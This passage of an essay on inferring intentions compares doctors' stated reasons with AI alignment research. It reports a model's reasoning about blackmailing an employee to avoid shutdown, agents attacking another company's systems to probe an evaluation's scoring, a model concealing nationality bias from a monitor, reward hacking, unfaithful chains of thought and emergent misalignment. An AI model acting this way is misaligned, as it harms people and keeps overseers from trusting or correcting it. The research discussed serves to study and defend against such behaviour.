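- The classifiers saw text as well as actions, including the characters' own questions. "Can I tell what that scepter is worth from here?" comes close to announcing an interest in wealth. Starace and Soule report near-perfect accuracy for motivations in all their conditions, however, so the questions cannot be the whole explanation.
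- A prompt told the model which outlook to play, which doesn't guarantee that the outlook guided its choices. In one game, a "chaotic evil" character reported a warden's cruelty to the authorities and received a consistency score of 0.9.
- The classifiers did badly on games played by three other language models. They identified 59–64% of motivations and 11–22% of outlooks, and assigned 99% of one model's games to "lawful good."

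The 34% figure is therefore not a general limit on what behavior can reveal about values. The study also did not test whether a classifier could identify the intention behind a single act. A character's outlook is a lasting disposition, and a compassionate character can still help a particular stranger for a reward.

More observation eventually separates two outlooks if they lead to even slightly different behavior. Suppose a good character helps in 80% of encounters and a neutral one in 75%. After 100 independent encounters with the good character, the evidence would typically favor "good" by only about two to one. After 1,000, the ratio would be about 1,100 to one. If both characters helped exactly 80% of the time in every kind of encounter, no number of encounters would separate them. A classifier that sees only one game at a time may fail because the outlooks produce the same behavior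 or because the game is too short.

A longer record can include what a person does after an act. A doctor who injects a drug to relieve pain has a reason to come back, ask whether the pain has stopped and try something else if it hasn't, while one who injects it to hasten death has a reason to come back and check the pulse. The two colleagues might differ in the same way if something besides their shared values guides them. But if hospital rules require every doctor to check both pain and pulse, their follow-up may look the same too.

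## What stated reasons and records of reasoning add

The health economist has not yet asked the doctors why they gave the drug. Anscombe gave a reason to take their answers seriously. She held that people know what they are doing intentionally, and why, without observing themselves.

### Knowledge without observation

Speaks illustrates the idea with a student who says, "I am going to fail this exam." The student can support this as a prediction with evidence, such as having failed every other exam in the course, but will explain it as an intention by giving a reason for wanting to fail, such as annoying their parents. A student who intends to fail hasn't inferred the outcome from their past results.

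Anscombe compared this kind of knowledge to the way people know the position of their limbs. Someone with a bent knee doesn't usually infer from a tingle that it is bent. She thought people can know the causes of some of their actions in the same way. Someone who opens the door after hearing a knock relies on hearing to know about the knock, but needs no further evidence to know that they opened the door because of it. A patient whose leg jerks when a doctor taps the knee has to find out that the tap caused the jerk. For Anscombe, this difference is why the question "Why did you do that?", asked in the sense that calls for a reason, applies to opening the door but not to the jerk.

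If this is right, doctor 1 doesn't need a thousand injection records to know what the injections were for. But a clerk pressing hard to make ten carbon copies at once may not know whether all ten are coming out, and still makes them intentionally. Kieran Setiya allows for this with a weaker principle, that anyone who acts intentionally is doing *something* they believe they are doing. The clerk at least knows that they are writing. People can also deceive themselves about their reasons. Speaks sees no way for Anscombe's account to avoid this objection, and Davidson had already accepted that the man who poisoned Charles could be wrong about which of his two motives moved him.

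Speaks also thinks that Anscombe's account gets the order of explanation backwards. When people walk to the refrigerator intentionally, that explains how they know without looking that they are doing it, and their knowledge isn't what makes the walking intentional. On that view, a doctor's answer is evidence, possibly misleading, of an intention that exists independently of the answer.

### Mistaken and dishonest answers

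The best-known evidence that sincere explanations can be wrong comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one demonstration, shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behavior as an outsider would, by thinking of what usually causes such behavior.

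The shoppers were wrong about something that caused their choice but was not their reason for it. Nobody picks stockings *in order to* have the pair on the right, and the shoppers presumably knew they were trying to pick the best pair. So the result doesn't show that people are often wrong about their aims. It is a bigger problem in the case of the two colleagues who each value relief and an earlier death at 1.5. Both have two good reasons to inject, and people usually explain that doctors give painkillers to relieve pain. If the colleagues rely on that explanation instead of remembering what moved them, both will sincerely say "to relieve the pain," and the economist won't learn what moved either of them.

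Lying is easier to represent in the softmax model, because an answer is another choice with its own rewards. Suppose doctors 1 and 2 each value telling the truth at 4. In an interview on the record, a doctor who claims to have aimed at the patient's death also loses 7 for a ruined career. In an anonymous survey, there is no such loss. The economist starts with odds of nine to one in favor of doctor 1.

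| The doctor's answer | Odds after an anonymous survey | Odds after an interview on the record |
|---|---|---|
| "To relieve the pain" | 491 to 1 for doctor 1 | 9.4 to 1 for doctor 1 |
| "To hasten the death" | 6 to 1 for doctor 2 | 315 to 1 for doctor 2 |

On the record, doctor 2 lies 95% of the time, so the respectable answer barely changes the odds. A confession is much stronger evidence on the record than in the survey, because doctor 1 would lose their career by confessing falsely. An ethics committee hears answers only on the record, so it will learn almost nothing unless a doctor confesses, which is rare.

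### Words as part of a plan

Some methods of reward inference already treat speech as a choice. Tan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that works out what a person wants from both their movements and their requests. It assumes that the person behaves as follows:

1. The person has a goal and makes a plan for both themselves and the assistant.
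2. The person acts on the plan, with softmax noise.
3. From time to time, the person picks a few important steps from the plan and asks for them in ordinary language.

CLIPS then runs this model backwards. For each possible goal and plan, it calculates

P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(plan | goal) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan).

A language model supplies the last factor by estimating how likely someone would be to ask for those steps in those words. In one puzzle, a person asks for a red key when there are three. The words fit all three equally well, but the person's movements make sense only if the person is heading for the yellow gem. That gem requires the second key, so CLIPS fetches it.

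The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in which the person wanted one of four gems behind locked doors, and on 25 problems in a simulated household. They also tested versions that ignored either the words or the actions. The table shows the average probability each version assigned to the person's true goal.

| Evidence used | Gems | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 0.74 | 0.63 |
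| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

With four gems, guessing would give 0.25, so the actions alone were nearly useless. But adding them to the words raised the figure from 0.55 to 0.74. Human raters who saw both gave the true gem an average probability of 0.67. No method could have reached 1, because some problems fit more than one goal.

In this model, what a person says depends on their *plan*, and the reward function affects it only through that plan. In the earlier case of a doctor who has decided between two equally good drugs, "I've ordered the first one" reveals a decision that we couldn't infer from the doctor's values. The two colleagues could also say different things because their plans differ. A model in which their answers depended only on their values would predict the same answers from both.

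CLIPS also assumes that the person wants the assistant to understand them, so it doesn't account for a speaker who describes a plan they don't have. This assumption is reasonable for someone asking for a key, but poor for doctor 2 in front of a committee.

Raters can attach reasons to preference labels in the same way. If each doctor in the economist's pooled, anonymous survey had added a reason, such as "she could have had another month," the economist could have separated the two groups without knowing who had answered. Raters can also use a written reason to point out a difference that the options don't contain. For example, "I chose the injection for the pain" distinguishes relief from death even in a ward where the two always occur together. But raters choose their reasons as well as their labels, and may give whichever reason sounds best.

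### The same code with two stated purposes

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment that resembles the injection example. They fine-tuned language models, which means that they trained finished models further on a small set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a programming task and an assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw. The researchers made two versions:

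- In the *insecure* version, the user hadn't asked for flawed code, and the assistant gave no warning.
- In the *educational* version, the assistant's replies were the same, but the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security.

They also trained models on secure code for comparison.

Models trained on the insecure version praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that they found it in 20% of answers to eight selected questions, but in 6% of answers to a set of 48 questions they had fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.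 Models trained on the secure and educational versions did not show it.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) restates the original team's explanation that an assistant could give a teacher flawed code without being malicious. Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose a malicious assistant would slip in a flaw half the time and a helpful one 1% of the time. If a model starts out treating a helpful assistant as 1,000 times more likely, two flawed replies make a malicious one 2.5 times as likely as a helpful one. If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the odds would not change.

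Later results weaken this contrast. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational version and found almost no misbehavior on the standard questions. When they wrapped the same questions in a message saying that the user was preparing class materials and had a legitimate purpose, the rate rose to 7.1%. In one answer, the model said that women belong in the kitchen. With the same wrapper, models trained on secure code stayed near zero, as did GPT-4o trained on the educational version (0.3%). So the stated purpose in the training data did not always keep GPT-4.1 from learning to misbehave. In part, the model learned to misbehave when a prompt stated a similar purpose.

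Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose that a model "perceives" malign intent in its training examples and moves away from its usual helpful character to match, and that a stated explanation makes the examples less surprising, so the model changes less. They tested this by adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example. Models trained this way misbehaved much less once the sentence was removed, although they still wrote insecure code. A similar sentence that didn't mention bad behavior had no such effect. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found in four settings that asking for an unwanted behavior during training reduced how much of it the model learned.

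Tan, Woodruff and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This result is hard to explain in terms of malice, because such tastes involve no bad intention. The researchers suggest that the model perceives one anyway, but it may be responding to something broader, such as being at odds with other people.

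*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as flawed code, strengthens internal features that correspond to misaligned characters, including one for a "toxic persona." In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues strengthened single features of this kind in well-behaved models, which then misbehaved in up to 62% of answers. They also searched a million web documents for text that activates the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. On this account, training on flawed code moves the model toward a kind of character it had already learned from earlier training text.

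Nadaf compares that idea with a more mundane one, that training on bad code happens to push the same internal directions that control other behavior. He measured the first training step in a model with 14 billion parameters. For 69% of the groups of test questions, the step moved the model further toward misaligned answers when the code had no educational request, but the difference was only about 7% of the movement that both versions shared. After full training, the models trained on insecure code did not misbehave more often. They misbehaved in 1.8 to 5.2% of answers, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for models trained on the educational version. This is one model, and smaller than some of those that Betley and colleagues used, but the result means that the contrast between the two versions is not a reliable feature of language models in general.

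### Training on reasons

Reasons can also help good behavior carry over to more situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a similar temptation, but this lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%.

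They then made new examples by instructing the model to think carefully about ethics and be open about its reasoning as it wrote its replies, and they deleted these instructions before training. The assistant still resisted every time, but it tended to discuss its values instead of ignoring the temptation. Training on the best set of these examples lowered the rate to about 3%.

The assistant resisted every temptation in both sets, but the second set taught the model much more. Refusing to sabotage a rival is consistent with many lessons, from "avoid this kind of story" to "don't deceive the people you work for," and the written reasons make some of these more likely than others. The instructions changed everything the model wrote, so the replies may also have differed in other ways. But another result supports the same explanation. Kutasov and colleagues made a small set of conversations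 in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice, and it worked as well as a set of temptations 28 times its size. When they skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, misbehavior went back up to 19%.

These experiments show what models learn from text, not what an observer may conclude about a person. In the code experiment, the record included the purpose. The replies matched but the requests differed, so an observer who read both wouldn't call the two exchanges behaviorally identical. Training also has the same effect whether a stated purpose is true or false. An attacker who writes "this is for my class" produces the same example as a teacher who writes it. Researchers assembled the insecure examples to see how training on them would affect a model, so there was no malicious programmer for the model to be right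 about, whereas the economist needs to be right about a particular doctor.

The results also do not show why the trained models behave better. In the Kutasov experiments, "reasoning" means the explanation the assistant gives the user. A model could learn both to write thoughtful explanations and to act well without learning the former causing the latter.

### Reasoning written before the act

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, usually called a chain of thought, has an advantage over a doctor's answer to the economist because it comes before the act and can help to produce it. It can even have the structure of Anscombe's series of "Why?" questions. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model that has been told to serve American interests and learns that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down. The model writes that a shutdown would end its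 ability to serve those interests, so it must prevent one, and that the best way is to use what it knows about Kyle's affair. If the text is accurate, the model intends the blackmail as a means to avoid shutdown, and avoiding shutdown as a means to its assigned goal. The blackmail alone would also fit a model that wanted to survive for its own sake.

Investigators have used such text to distinguish motives in a real case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which AI agents attacked another company's systems. It concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how an evaluation was scoring them, rather than to steal its answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that this was the most common motive in the agents' written reasoning, and that others included finding solutions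 to particular tasks.

How far to trust a chain of thought depends on whether it mentions what drove the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning left out the hint that had changed the answer, much as the shoppers left out what had influenced them when they explained their choice of stockings.

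Training can make the omission worse. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarized loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Its training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of the other nationalities more critically. Someone reading the summaries would find reasons for each decision, but never nationality. It is unclear whether the model was planning to fool the monitor or had just acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. In late 2025, Smith and colleagues thought that researchers could soundly use written reasoning to label deception in the models of the time, but warned that this might not last.

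There are signs that written reasoning will become less useful as evidence of a model's intentions. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that doesn't need to write out a plan to carry it out may leave no record of the plan, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

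### Turning internal activity into text

Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on ways to read a model's internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, which uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a snapshot of the model's activity, a long list of numbers, and describes it in words. The second receives only the words and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

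When they used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They confirmed these findings with other methods. Such beliefs can undermine the probes described earlier.

The descriptions could still be wrong. Training rewards them only for letting the second copy rebuild the numbers, not for being true or even readable, so in principle the two copies could develop a code that people can't interpret. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs some monitors based on tools of this kind but considers them too unreliable to be the main safeguard.

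Even an accurate description of an agent's thoughts would not settle why it acted, because a thought can be present without causing the act. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. The title suggests that the models know what they are doing. The signal might represent that knowledge, or some feature of the tasks on which models tend to cheat.

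Researchers can test whether an internal state drives behavior by changing it, as Vetter and colleagues did when they strengthened persona features. Nadaf instead blocked a small set of internal directions throughout training on bad advice, and the rate of broad misbehavior fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random set of the same size changed nothing. However, the model also failed to learn the bad advice itself, so the directions he blocked were not specific to the broader misbehavior.

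Even this kind of experiment could fail with the two colleagues. Suppose they were machines, and the economist could switch off all concern for relief in the one who had acted to relieve pain. That colleague would still value an earlier death at 1.5, which is enough reason to inject, and might now inject for that reason. The economist, seeing the same injection, could wrongly conclude that relief had never been the aim. To avoid this mistake, the economist would have to leave both reasons in place and trace which one led to the act.
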